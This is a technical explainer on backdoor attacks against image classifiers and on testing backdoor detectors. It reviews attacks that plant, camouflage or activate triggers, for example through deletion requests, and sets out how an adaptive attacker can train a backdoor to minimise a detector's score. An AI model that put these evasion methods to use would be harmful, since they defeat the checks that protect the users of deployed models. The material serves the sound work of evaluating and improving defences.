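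The "before" column is a no-attack control, one of the paper's strengths. On ImageNet, the trigger had almost no effect until the researchers changed the weights. The CIFAR-10 controls are higher, at 7% to 10%. The target label was "truck", and trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so the researchers probably included trucks in the count. If so, the 73.37% is slightly too high, and the rate for the other nine classes would be about 70%.

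A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large relative increase in errors. ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.7 points, but its error rate rose more than fivefold, from 0.65% to 3.36%. A buyer who knew the original model's published accuracy could notice this increase.

DBIA was less effective on convolutional networks, an older and still common type of image classifier. On ResNet50, the ASR reached only 33.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.90% to 61.55%. On VGG19, the ASR was 33.20% and clean accuracy fell by 18 points. Lv and colleagues suggest that attention is harder to locate in these networks. A tester should therefore not assume that a result for one type of network applies to another.

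Wang and colleagues' attack requires access to the model's weights but uses no substitute images or stamped pattern. In their example, the attacker downloads a face-recognition model and fine-tunes it on photographs of Alice, who is not registered in the system, so that it identifies her as Candy, a registered user. The attacker then republishes the model, and Alice can enter any building that installs it. Under the definition used here, Alice's face is the trigger because it is the condition that activates the planted behaviour, although Wang and colleagues call the attack "trigger-free".

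To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, the attacker keeps an untouched copy and penalises the altered model when its answers differ from the copy's. The attacker also penalises changes to the weights that seem most important to the original task. Both penalties are calculated from the photographs of Alice alone.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 80 classes of everyday objects, on 20 people's faces and on nine of the ten handwritten digits. They attacked the classifiers using images that the classifiers had not learned to recognise, and kept 20% of these images to measure the ASR. Each attack took between 85 and 137 seconds. The researchers counted an attack as complete if its ASR was comparable to the model's ordinary accuracy, which ranged from 63.1% to 98.7%. They did not expect the ASR to be as high as a stamped trigger would give.

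A no-attack control is particularly important here. A classifier trained to recognize 20 people, with no "unknown" option, must label Alice as one of those 20, and it may already label many of her photographs as Candy. Likewise, a digit classifier trained without any 9s may label most 9s as 4s. The attack's effect is the increase over that starting rate. Wang and colleagues list three measures (ASR, accuracy gap and time), none of which includes the starting rate.

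Their "accuracy gap" is the share of test images on which the original and altered models give different labels, so it measures fidelity rather than a difference in accuracy. In the invented road-sign example, the gap would be 11.8%, although the accuracies differ by 2.9 points. Results from different papers are comparable only if they report the same quantity.

When Wang and colleagues increased the attack's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the ASR generally rose and clean accuracy fell. Both figures should therefore come from the same altered model. Adding public face photographs improved both figures for the face classifier. Adding similar data made little difference for the everyday objects, whose classes have less in common than faces do.

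### Contributing samples to a dataset the attacker cannot see

A customer or supplier may be able to add training samples without seeing the rest of the dataset or the model. MetaPoison, a clean-label attack from 2020, was an early test of this route. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) reports that it also targeted hosted AutoML services, which automatically choose and train a model on data that customers upload. The paper classes MetaPoison as needing effective control over the training pipeline, but on a hosted service the provider runs the training and the attacker controls only the data.

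The attacker cannot choose the network or its training settings, and Cerreta and Costa cite a comparison by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which both greatly affected how well poisoning worked. A fair test would therefore upload the poisoned dataset several times, upload the same dataset without the poison as a control, and report how often the attack succeeded. It should also check whether the result is a backdoor, because some poisoning attacks make a model misclassify one particular image, with no trigger that works on others.

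Contributors can also attack through deletion requests. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the backdoor emerges once the provider deletes the images that had cancelled it. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) extends this idea to more kinds of trigger and more methods of deletion.

Huang and colleagues call the cancelling images camouflage. The attacker adds the trigger to them and also changes each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels to strengthen the effect. The attacker chooses these changes using an influence function, which estimates how altering one training image would affect a model's errors on other images. Because the attacker can't access the service's own model, they calculate this on a publicly available network.

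Huang and colleagues tested this on simulated services. For a traffic-sign classifier using a BadNets-style patch, the ASR was 22.15% while the camouflage was in place. After the simulated provider deleted the camouflage images and retrained from scratch, the ASR rose to 99.89%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.34% to 97.85%. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation, so providers may prefer to estimate and subtract the influence of the deleted images. One such method raised the ASR to 80.20% but lowered clean accuracy to 95.18%.

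A backdoor with an ASR of 22% is only partly hidden, and the amount of camouflage affects the ASR. On CIFAR-10, the ASR before deletion was 2.34% with 200 backdoor images and 1,000 camouflage images, and just over 31% with 1,000 backdoor images and 200 camouflage images. Reports on such attacks should therefore state the number of backdoor and camouflage images and the share of the training set they represent.

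The test needs three models: one trained without any of the attacker's images, one trained with all of them, and one from which the provider has deleted the camouflage. Huang and colleagues compare the second and third in their main results. Including the first would show how much of the 22% came from the partly hidden backdoor and how much from the patch confusing a clean classifier. In a separate control, they deleted random clean images instead of the camouflage, which shows how much damage the deletion method does by itself.

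Huang and colleagues also compared their attack with BAMU, Zhang and colleagues' version. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate before deletion was 36.71% for BAMU and 21.94% for the newer attack. Both reached 100% after retraining from scratch. After approximate deletion, BAMU reached 50.10% and the newer attack reached 80.44%. This last comparison somewhat favours the newer attack, because Zhang and colleagues designed BAMU for deletion by retraining and Huang and colleagues had to adapt it.

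The claim that the attacker cannot see the data also needs qualifying, because Huang and colleagues set aside 10% of the training set for the attacker to use in preparing the camouflage. In their threat model, the attacker would collect similar images from public sources. Those might match the provider's data less closely, so a stricter test would use images from a separate source. The attacker's network, however, did not need to closely match the provider's. Across nine combinations of the two, the ASR after approximate deletion ranged from about 75% to 90%.

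Huang and colleagues tried three model scanners, including *AEVA*, and none flagged the camouflaged backdoor before deletion. A scanner's failure to flag it is evidence that the camouflage worked only if the scanner can find the same backdoor without camouflage. Huang and colleagues write that all three could, but by their own threshold *AEVA* missed the uncamouflaged backdoor on two of the four datasets, so its results on those two do not show that the camouflage worked.

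The provider can also check the deletion requests. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a check for services that split their data among several smaller models and combine the answers. It compares the smaller models' predictions to find suspicious requests. With three models, the check reduced the ASR on traffic signs from 100% to 1.68%, but with five models the ASR was still 55.40%.

The attack also requires a provider that changes its model in response to deletion requests. Huang and colleagues name companies that accept such requests, but a company can delete a stored record without removing its influence from a trained model. Their simulations show what could happen if a provider also removed that influence. The city should ask its vendor whether deletion requests change the model, and repeat any backdoor test after one that does.

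### Sending queries only

An attacker who can only send queries cannot change the model, but may be able to use it for an unintended task. Cerreta and Costa discuss an earlier technique for doing this, called adversarial reprogramming. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, who introduced it, made a classifier of ordinary photographs recognise handwritten digits by adding a single computed pattern to every input. The technique usually needs gradients, which hosted services do not provide.

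Cerreta and Costa's tool, BADAAS, looks for a similar effect through queries. The attacker builds a wrapper, a program that alters each input before sending it and then reinterprets the answer. In the first experiment, the wrapper made a digit classifier distinguish the handwritten letters A and B. It overlaid each letter with a mask that brightened some regions and darkened others, and read the answer "4" as A and "8" as B.

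BADAAS finds the mask by a genetic search, which imitates natural selection:

1. It creates 32 random masks.
2. It applies each mask to 400 As and 400 Bs and sends the results to the classifier.
3. It scores each mask by the confidence that the classifier gives to "4" for the As and "8" for the Bs, with a small deduction for complicated masks.
4. It keeps the best masks, combines and randomly changes them to produce new ones, and repeats the process for up to 400 generations.

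On 2,000 letters reserved for testing, the best mask gave 97.9% accuracy on As and 95.0% on Bs. Cerreta and Costa do not report accuracy on the same letters without a mask, so the result does not show how much the mask contributed. A handwritten A can look like a 4 and a B like an 8, so the classifier might have separated many of them without the mask.

Cerreta and Costa describe the classifier as returning only labels, but step 3 uses confidence scores. The result therefore applies to an interface that returns scores, and another experiment would be needed to show that labels alone are enough.

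The second experiment used a content filter from FalconsAI that gives each image a probability of being "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa searched for masks that would make the filter sort photographs of faces by the ethnicity, age or gender recorded in a public dataset. They ran three searches for each task and then combined the three masks by a weighted vote:

| Task | Accuracy in the three searches | Accuracy of the combined vote |
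|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity (labelled black or white) | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Age (25 and under, or over 25) | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Gender (labelled male or female) | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

Guessing would give about 50%, since the classes were balanced. The counts for each single-mask result add up to 500 faces, so a result of 86% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the vote's one-point gain on ethnicity could be due to chance. The figures for age and gender are well above guessing but too low for reliable use. The experiment also lacks a control without a mask. A suitable control would score each unaltered face with the filter, set the best cut-off on the search images, and measure how well that cut-off separates the groups.

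Cerreta and Costa call this an attack "in the wild", but they appear to have run the filter on their own computer. Each search needed up to 25.6 million queries (32 masks × 800 images × 1,000 generations). This took about five hours locally, but would take about a month at ten queries a second, an arbitrary but plausible limit for a customer account. They note that a provider could watch for many similar queries or limit their number, but they did not test either measure.

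#### Whether using an existing bias is a backdoor

Cerreta and Costa argue that the attacker activates a backdoor instead of installing one. They reason that a backdoor gives its owner a hidden second task that runs on someone else's system. A classifier trained for one purpose may also have learned to recognise other attributes, and the wrapper makes that ability usable. The provider pays for the computing and may take the blame for the result. On this view, it does not matter whether the second task came from an attacker or from ordinary training.

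BADAAS is not a backdoor under the definition used here, because nobody planted the behaviour. There is therefore no poisoned data to find and no altered model to replace. Other customers are also unaffected, because their inputs do not pass through the wrapper, whereas a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a road sign can affect anyone who relies on the city's cameras. The attack is closer to adversarial reprogramming, and "misuse of a hosted model" describes it better than "backdoor". It is still a risk to providers, particularly if someone uses their model to sort people by ethnicity.

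How much the attacker gains is also uncertain. The search for the face masks used 7,000 labelled photographs, and someone who has those could train a classifier directly. It would therefore be useful to compare the wrapper with a small model trained on the same photographs without the service. If the small model did better, the attacker would have little reason to send millions of queries, except to shift the cost or the blame to the provider.

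Cerreta and Costa suggest that BADAAS could also test models for bias. In 12 searches on the ethnicity task, every resulting mask made the filter assign faces labelled white to "nsfw". They say this does not prove a bias in the filter's training data. The evidence may be even weaker than they suppose, because their scoring formula rewards one fixed pairing of groups and labels. If all 12 searches used the same pairing, their results would agree because of the settings. Running half of the searches with the pairing reversed would test this.

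#### Whether the search needs gradients

BADAAS chooses which regions of the mask to change partly at random, but favours those that matter most to the classifier's decision, which it identifies from saliency maps. For these maps, Cerreta and Costa cite a method published in 2014 by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. In its original form, the method calculates the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which requires access to the inside of the network. Cerreta and Costa say that their attacker has no such access, and do not explain how the attacker would obtain the maps through a service's interface.

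There may be ways around this problem. The search gives every region some chance of changing, so it could run without saliency maps, though perhaps more slowly. An attacker could also calculate the maps on a different model or estimate the gradients from queries. Estimating them one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a single 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the size the filter accepts. A fair test would run the search without saliency maps, or obtain them through queries and count those queries in the total. The experiments support the claim that a mask can repurpose a classifier, but they don't yet fully support the claim that an attacker can find one using queries alone.

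### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report on any of these attacks should contain. The example continues the invented case of the copied road-sign service. For an attack that alters weights or contributes samples, fidelity means agreement between the model with the backdoor and the same model without it. For an attack that uses only queries, fidelity and the change in clean accuracy do not apply, and accuracy on the attacker's own task replaces the ASR.

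| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the attacker's data came from, how much there was, and how closely it resembled the training data | 5,000 street photographs from the web, none from the vendor |
| Fidelity | Share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label | 882 of 1,000 (88.2%) |
| Queries and cost | Total queries including failed attempts, what the interface returned, computing time and which steps it covers | 50,000 queries returning hard labels; three hours on one graphics card for copying and planting |
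| Change in clean accuracy | Accuracy of the original, the clean copy and the backdoored copy, with separate results for each class | 93.4%, 90.5% and 89.9%; the largest fall in any class was 4 points |
| ASR | Success on real task inputs from classes other than the target, with the number tested | 760 of 800 stamped signs (95%) |
| No-attack control | The same stamped inputs on the clean copy and the original service | 24 of 800 (3%) on the clean copy; 16 of 800 (2%) on the original |

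## Building test models and scoring a detector

A customer who runs a detector on a hosted service gets a verdict but has no way to check it, because the customer does not know whether the service has a backdoor. Testers therefore try a detector first on models whose history they know. They train some models on clean data, plant backdoors in others, and count how often the detector's verdicts are right. A test usually has five steps:

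1. The testers train clean and backdoored models for the same task and keep a secret list of which is which.
2. They measure the clean accuracy of every model and the attack success rate (ASR) of every planted trigger.
3. They put each model behind a program that returns only what the real service would return, such as a hard label.
4. They set the detector's threshold on other models and then leave it alone.
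5. They run the detector on every test model and compare its verdicts with the list.

The program in step 3 should count queries and refuse any beyond the service's limit. It should also hide file names, dates and sizes, which could reveal that a model is backdoored.

The report should give counts as well as percentages. A detector that flags 9 of 10 backdoored road-sign classifiers has the same 90% detection rate as one that flags 90 of 100, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The report should also list the runs that produced no verdict. For *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran many of the defences and found that several did not finish within 10 hours. An unfinished run gives a customer no protection, so on a backdoored model it should count as a miss.

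### Choosing the models

The number of models needed depends partly on the detector. Some detectors learn from examples to tell clean models from backdoored ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these that need more than 1,000 models each, and introduces a detector that uses fewer than 30. In the paper's scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service, supplies the data, and checks whether the provider has added a backdoor. The authority also trains its own clean models, which differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. An honest provider's model would differ from them in the same ways.

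Most customers do not know what data or training recipe the provider used, so their clean test models should vary in both. Otherwise, the test will not show whether the detector flags clean models as backdoored just because they were trained in an unfamiliar way.

The test models should also resemble the service in size and architecture. Most papers Abad and colleagues reviewed used one to three types of model, typically from the ResNet family of convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. When Abad and colleagues tested detectors on models they had poisoned themselves, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. If a city's vendor uses a transformer, the city should ask for results on transformers.

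#### Pre-trained models

Many providers start from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests detectors on such models, using a benchmark of more than 30,000 models that covers common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, although the detectors' developers had reported strong performance. The researchers improved these detectors, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a detector based on convergence speed, which did better than the existing ones, but they concluded that the problem needs more work.

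A "data-free" detector, as the term is used here, needs no clean samples and makes no assumptions about the attack, but it may still need more than queries. Popovic and colleagues classify two earlier data-free detectors, DF-TND and FreeEagle, as needing access to the inside of the model. The abstract of the USENIX paper rules out clean samples but does not limit the detectors to queries. That study is good evidence that a detector can fail on kinds of model its developers never tried, but it does not measure how well detectors work through an interface.

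#### Triggers, poisoning rates and training

The planted triggers should cover the kinds in the threat model, at several sizes. A detector that searches only for small patches may do very well in a test where every trigger is a small patch. Most of the evaluations that Abad and colleagues reviewed used simple, visible triggers, and the newest of the five most common attacks was from 2021. In their own test, detectors found successful BadNets backdoors across different models but missed successful ones planted with Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

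Simple attacks still belong in the test, because a defence that copes with a difficult attack can fail on an easy one. One defence that Abad and colleagues tested left a BadNets backdoor with an attack success rate of 93.8%.

Some threat models include semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural kind of input rather than an added pattern. Berta and colleagues cite an example in which the trigger is a green car. They report that detectors designed for patterns work poorly on semantic backdoors, so a good result on stickers does not mean a detector will find semantic triggers.

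The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, can change the result even when it barely changes the ASR. *Prompting the Unseen* reports these figures for its detector, BProm, on CIFAR-10 models with a blended trigger:

| Poisoning rate | ASR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% | 0.607 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 0.933 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 1.000 |

The backdoor works almost perfectly at all three rates, but detection ranges from slightly better than chance to perfect. The paper calls the variation in AUROC "minor fluctuations", but the variation in the first row is large. A test that used only the 20% rate would have missed the weakness. According to Abad and colleagues, the most common rates in the literature are 1% and 5%.

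A detector's accuracy also depends on how intensely the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied this intensity and found that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks were much worse at identifying backdoors planted with more aggressive or more conservative training than the default. A test set that contains only backdoors planted with the default training can therefore overstate a detector's accuracy.

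Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. Four architectures, five triggers, three sizes and three poisoning rates make 180 combinations, and ten models for each would require 1,800 models. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 experiments. A tester with less computing power can test a random sample of combinations, or concentrate on those that fit the threat model. The city's photographer, for example, can supply at most 300 images, so a 20% poisoning rate would be unrealistic unless the training set were very small.

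### Setting the threshold on separate models

A threshold chosen after seeing the test results will usually look better than it is. In the earlier example with six road-sign classifiers, a threshold of 0.65 gave no false alarms only because the highest score among the clean classifiers was 0.6. The next clean classifier might score 0.7, which would be a false alarm.

Testers can avoid this by training a separate group of models for setting the threshold. To aim for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, they could score 100 clean models and set the threshold so that five score above it. They then apply that threshold to new models. If the detector also learns from reference models, those form a third group. Models with a common origin, such as copies fine-tuned from the same download, should stay in the same group. Otherwise the detector may do well on the test by picking up features of that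 origin.

Berta and colleagues set their threshold using a pool of clean and poisoned models that the authority trained. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, and a higher score is more suspicious. They choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When they score a model from the pool, they leave it out of both the median and the choice of threshold so that it does not affect its own result.

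A threshold that works for one task may not work for another. Abad and colleagues found that developers had chosen the settings of most defences by experiment, with no clear method for choosing them in a new situation. They therefore ran each defence with its default settings, and the results varied widely between datasets. They acknowledge that tuning might have improved several of the defences. A customer who cannot train test models would also have to rely on the defaults, so the untuned results are more relevant to that customer.

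### How selection flatters a detector

Testers often leave out backdoors that do not work well enough. *Prompting the Unseen*, for instance, used attack settings meant to ensure an ASR of at least 98% in its main comparison. Such a rule can make a detector look better, particularly one that searches for a trigger with a high ASR. The figures below are invented:

| ASR of the planted trigger | Backdoored models | Models the detector catches |
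|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| 50% to below 98% | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| All models | 100 | 71 (71%) |

The reported detection rate would be 95% with the 98% rule and 71% without it. The backdoors the rule excludes are still dangerous, since a sticker that works on 70% of stop signs could cause many accidents.

Requiring a minimum attack success rate (ASR) is reasonable, because a failed attack leaves nothing to detect. Two of the attacks that Abad and colleagues tried on handwritten digits had a low ASR, and the researchers did not blame the detectors for missing them. Testers should choose the minimum before running the detector, base it on how much harm a trigger could do, and report results for each range of ASR.

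Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a backdoored model. In one experiment in *Prompting the Unseen*, the planted trigger had an attack success rate of only 1.6%, yet the paper's detector, BProm, separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly. Flagging such a model is correct if the detector is meant to find poisoned training data, but it is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find triggers that work.

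The result could also mean that the detector is responding to some effect of the altered training data other than the backdoor. Testers can check by training extra models on images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the models don't learn a backdoor. If the detector flags these models as often as the backdoored ones, it is probably reacting to the altered images.

### Triggers in clean models

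A clean model can have a functional trigger, an input change that reaches the chosen ASR even though nobody planted it. A classifier learns which features go with each class, and some of those features can outweigh the rest of the image. If a road-sign classifier relies heavily on a red ring to recognise speed limits, a patch that looks like part of a red ring may push many other signs towards that label. A larger patch makes this easier because it covers more of the original sign.

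Such triggers cause false alarms in detectors that use trigger inversion. These detectors search for an input change that makes the model give many inputs the same label, and treat finding one as evidence of a backdoor.

Popovic and colleagues consider any trigger with a high ASR a vulnerability, "whether a deliberate or accidental" one. That makes sense for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use, but a city that wants to accuse its vendor of sabotage also needs to show that the trigger was deliberate. Testers should therefore decide beforehand whether the detector must distinguish deliberate triggers from accidental ones.

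Clean controls show how common these triggers are. The testers run the same search, with the same number of queries, on clean models for the same task, and record the highest ASR it finds on each. Suppose that they search 100 clean road-sign classifiers for patches with an ASR of at least 80%, and get these invented results:

| Largest patch allowed | Clean classifiers with a functional trigger |
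|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 4 of 100 |
| 10% of the image | 35 of 100 |

An 80% threshold gives a false positive rate of 4% for small patches but 35% for larger ones. A tester searching for larger patches therefore needs a higher threshold.

The testers can also test the clean models with a patch they found on the suspect service. If the patch works on most of them, it probably exploits a feature that models learn from the task itself. If it works only on the suspect, a planted backdoor becomes more likely, though a clean model may also have a weakness that others lack.

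The planted triggers also need to be tested on a clean model. Berta and colleagues require that the inputs used to poison a model activate the target class in a clean model no more often than random natural inputs do.

These controls should leave out images from the target class, which inflate the ASR most on a clean model. Popovic and colleagues include these images but note that they make little difference when the ASR is close to 100%.

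Detectors that check single inputs should also be tested on clean models. *Prompting the Unseen* reports that one such detector, SCALE-UP, had an AUROC of 0.79 on a model with a BadNets backdoor and 0.51 on a clean model. The second value is unsurprising because the trigger has no effect on a clean model. For a clean model, an operator needs to know how many ordinary inputs the detector would reject.

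### How many alarms are right

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong most of the time in use, because most services may be clean. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 services have a backdoor, and that a detector has a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored services | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean services | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

The detector raises about 58 alarms, of which 9 are right, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of services with a backdoor, D the detection rate and F the FPR, then:

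share of alarms that are right = p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F)

In a test with 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, the same detector would raise 95 alarms, and 90 of them, or about 95%, would be correct. Readers learn very little about real services from that percentage alone, because the testers chose to make half the models backdoored.

An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 15%, which justifies a closer look but not cancelling a contract. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.1%. A different kind of check would add more than repeating the test, which may not help much because a false alarm caused by a trigger in a clean model is likely to occur again.

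Reducing the FPR helps more than raising the detection rate. At an FPR of 1%, almost half of the alarms would be correct, but at 5%, only about 17% would be, even if the detector caught all ten backdoors.

A tester who chooses a threshold by maximising Youden's J gives equal weight to the detection rate and the FPR, whatever the share of backdoored services. For the detector above, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If a stricter threshold lowered the detection rate to 70% and the FPR to 0.5%, J would fall to 0.695, and the tester would reject the stricter threshold. On the 1,000 services, however, the stricter threshold would give 7 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so about 59% of its alarms would be right. It would also miss two more backdoors, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm that a backdoor could do.

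### What a small test can rule out

A detector that raises no alarms on 30 clean models has a measured FPR of zero, but its true FPR may be well above that. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a rate measured in a small sample. Its upper limit is:

upper limit = [r + z²/2n + z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the measured rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When r is zero, the formula simplifies to z²/(n + z²). With 30 trials, that is 3.84/33.84, or about 11%.

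Likewise, a detector that finds none of 30 planted backdoors could still have a true detection rate of about 11%. A detector that raises no false alarms in 30 trials could still have an FPR of about 11%, which would mean about 112 false alarms among the 990 clean services in the example above.

*Prompting the Unseen* used 30 clean and 30 backdoored models in its main comparison. Even where BProm separated them perfectly, a test of that size cannot rule out an FPR as high as 10%. Abad and colleagues tested detectors on ten backdoored models, which gives still less certainty. If a detector catches all ten, the lower confidence limit for its detection rate is about 72%.

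A tester needs at least 73 clean models with no false alarms to bring the upper limit for the FPR below 5%, and at least 381 to bring it below 1%. These numbers apply only if the models are independent and resemble the services the customer will use the detector on. Thirty copies of one pre-trained model with slightly different fine-tuning provide less evidence than thirty models trained separately.

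Results can also change when testers repeat the same experiment. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a BadNets attack with a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence varied greatly for more than half. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well as the average.

### Public test sets

Public test sets save researchers from training their own models and let them test different detectors on the same ones. TrojAI is a leaderboard where detectors compete on a pool of clean and poisoned models, and NIST has run a series of test rounds for it. Berta and colleagues note that most of the poisoned models have patch triggers and none has a semantic backdoor. Their own detector does not fit the leaderboard's format because it needs the full clean dataset and several clean models. Entrants in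 the Trojan Detection Challenge had to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. BackdoorBench is a framework for comparing defences under the same settings, but Abad and colleagues criticise it for covering only 12 defences and a limited range of threat models.

None of the three puts a detector in the position of a customer who can only send queries. TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge give detectors the models, including the weights, and BackdoorBench includes defences that need the weights. A high rank on one of these leaderboards is therefore not evidence that a detector would work on a hosted service.

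The models are still useful for testing query access. A tester can download them, put them behind a program like the one in step 3, and run detectors that use only queries. The tester should report what the program returned and how many queries it allowed. Because developers may already have tuned their detectors on public models, the final test should include some newly trained ones.

### Why every test needs an adaptive attacker

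Detectors look for a feature that known backdoors share, so an attacker who has read about a detector can try to plant a backdoor without that feature. SODA, for example, looks for a semantic backdoor by scoring every class and checking whether one stands out. Berta and colleagues point out that an attacker might defeat it by planting a backdoor in every class, so that no class looks unusual.

About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 67% in papers at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. They add that considering an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works, since the attack tested may be weak.

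*Prompting the Unseen* shows how this can happen. Its adaptive tests include BadNets attacks with very low poisoning rates, and BProm's AUROC remained 1 even at 0.2%. But the blended trigger in the table above lowered the AUROC to 0.607 at a poisoning rate of 5%, with hardly any loss of ASR. An attacker who had read the paper would choose the blended trigger. Another obvious choice would be an all-to-all backdoor, in which the wrong label depends on the input's class, because the paper acknowledges that BProm struggles with these. The adaptive tests also cover clean-label attacks, but those were existing attacks that were not designed to defeat BProm.

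A stronger test gives the attacker the detector's code and lets them train against it. If the detector's score can be included in training, the attacker can minimise:

ordinary training loss + λ × detector's score

The ordinary loss is low when the model gives correct answers on clean inputs and the target label on triggered ones. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the attacker cannot include the detector's score in the training loss, they can plant many backdoors with different triggers and training recipes, run the detector on each, and keep the one with the lowest score.

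The report should give the ASR, the clean accuracy and the detection rate for each value of λ or each recipe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector catches 90% of ordinary backdoors with an ASR of 98%. If an adaptive attacker could reduce the detection rate to 30% while keeping an ASR of 95%, the detector would offer little protection against someone who knows about it. If the attacker could reach 30% only by lowering the ASR to 20%, the detector would still be useful, because evading it would make the attack fail most of the time.

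A detector's reported score should be its lowest detection rate among the adaptive attacks that remain dangerous. An average would be misleading because a real attacker can try them all in private and use only the best.

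## Inspecting a hosted classifier with queries alone

Trigger inversion is the search for one input change that gives many images the same label. A tester can do this without access to the classifier's internals. The first methods needed the model's gradients. Later ones estimate the gradients from confidence scores or hard labels, or do without them, but need more queries.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

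For each class, Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, finds the smallest change that makes a classifier assign every image to that class. It treats a class as infected if this change is unusually small. Making a clean classifier label every road sign "speed limit" requires repainting a good part of each picture. If someone has trained the classifier to label any sign with a small yellow sticker "speed limit", a change the size of the sticker is enough.

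Dong and colleagues restate the search as an optimisation. For a class c, the tester adjusts a mask m and a pattern p to minimise:

Σ loss(c, f(x')) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean images. For each clean image x, the stamped version is x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p, and f(x') is the classifier's confidence scores for it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score for class c, so it is about 3.9 when the score is 0.02 and about 0.02 when the score is 0.98. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which equals the number of covered pixels if every entry is 0 or 1. The weight λ balances getting stamped images classified as c against keeping the mask small. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images receive label c.

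The tester repeats the search for every class, so a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign needs 43 gradient-based searches.

### The outlier test

The searches produce one mask size per class, and the tester has to decide whether any is suspiciously small. In an invented example, a ten-class classifier gives sizes of 52, 49, 55, 50, 47, 53, 51, 48, 54 and 9 pixels.

The median is 50.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 41.5, and the median of those distances is 2.5. This second figure is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when one value is extreme. The anomaly index of a class is:

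index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. The last class has an index of 41.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 11. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it would report this class as infected. The next furthest class from the median, with a mask of 55 pixels, has an index of only 1.2.

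Real masks vary more than these. In one clean model that Dong and colleagues examined, Neural Cleanse found masks with sizes from 20.5 to 44.8 and wrongly flagged the smallest, which has an index of about 4.3. That mask was faint and spread over a large region, unlike a sticker. Neural Cleanse can produce such masks because it lets their entries take any value between 0 and 1.

Dong and colleagues found that the MAD test also performs poorly when there are few classes, because it assumes a normal distribution. They added a second rule, which flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. In the invented example, the cut-off is 12.6 pixels, so the 9-pixel mask fails both tests. In the clean model, the cut-off would be about 8.9 pixels, so the 20.5-pixel mask would pass the second rule.

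Both rules assume that most classes are clean. If an attacker infects five of ten classes, the mask sizes might be 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 47, 48, 50, 51 and 53. The median is then 29 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7. It also passes the second rule, since a quarter of 29 is 7.25.

### B3D: estimating gradients from confidence scores

B3D, the detector by Dong and colleagues, minimises the same quantity as Neural Cleanse without seeing any gradients. Instead of adjusting one mask and one pattern, it adjusts a probability distribution from which it draws many masks and patterns:

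1. For every pixel, B3D stores the probability that the mask covers it and a central value for its colour.
2. It draws 50 masks at random from these probabilities, stamps each on a batch of clean images, and calculates the loss from the confidence scores.
3. It raises the probability for pixels that tend to reduce the loss when the mask covers them, and lowers it for the others.
4. It draws 50 random variations of the colours and adjusts the central values in the same way.
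5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the search converges, then starts again for the next class.

Step 3 uses this estimate of the gradient, where g is the current probability for a pixel, F is the loss for one drawn mask and m is that mask's entry for the pixel:

average of F · 2(m − g)

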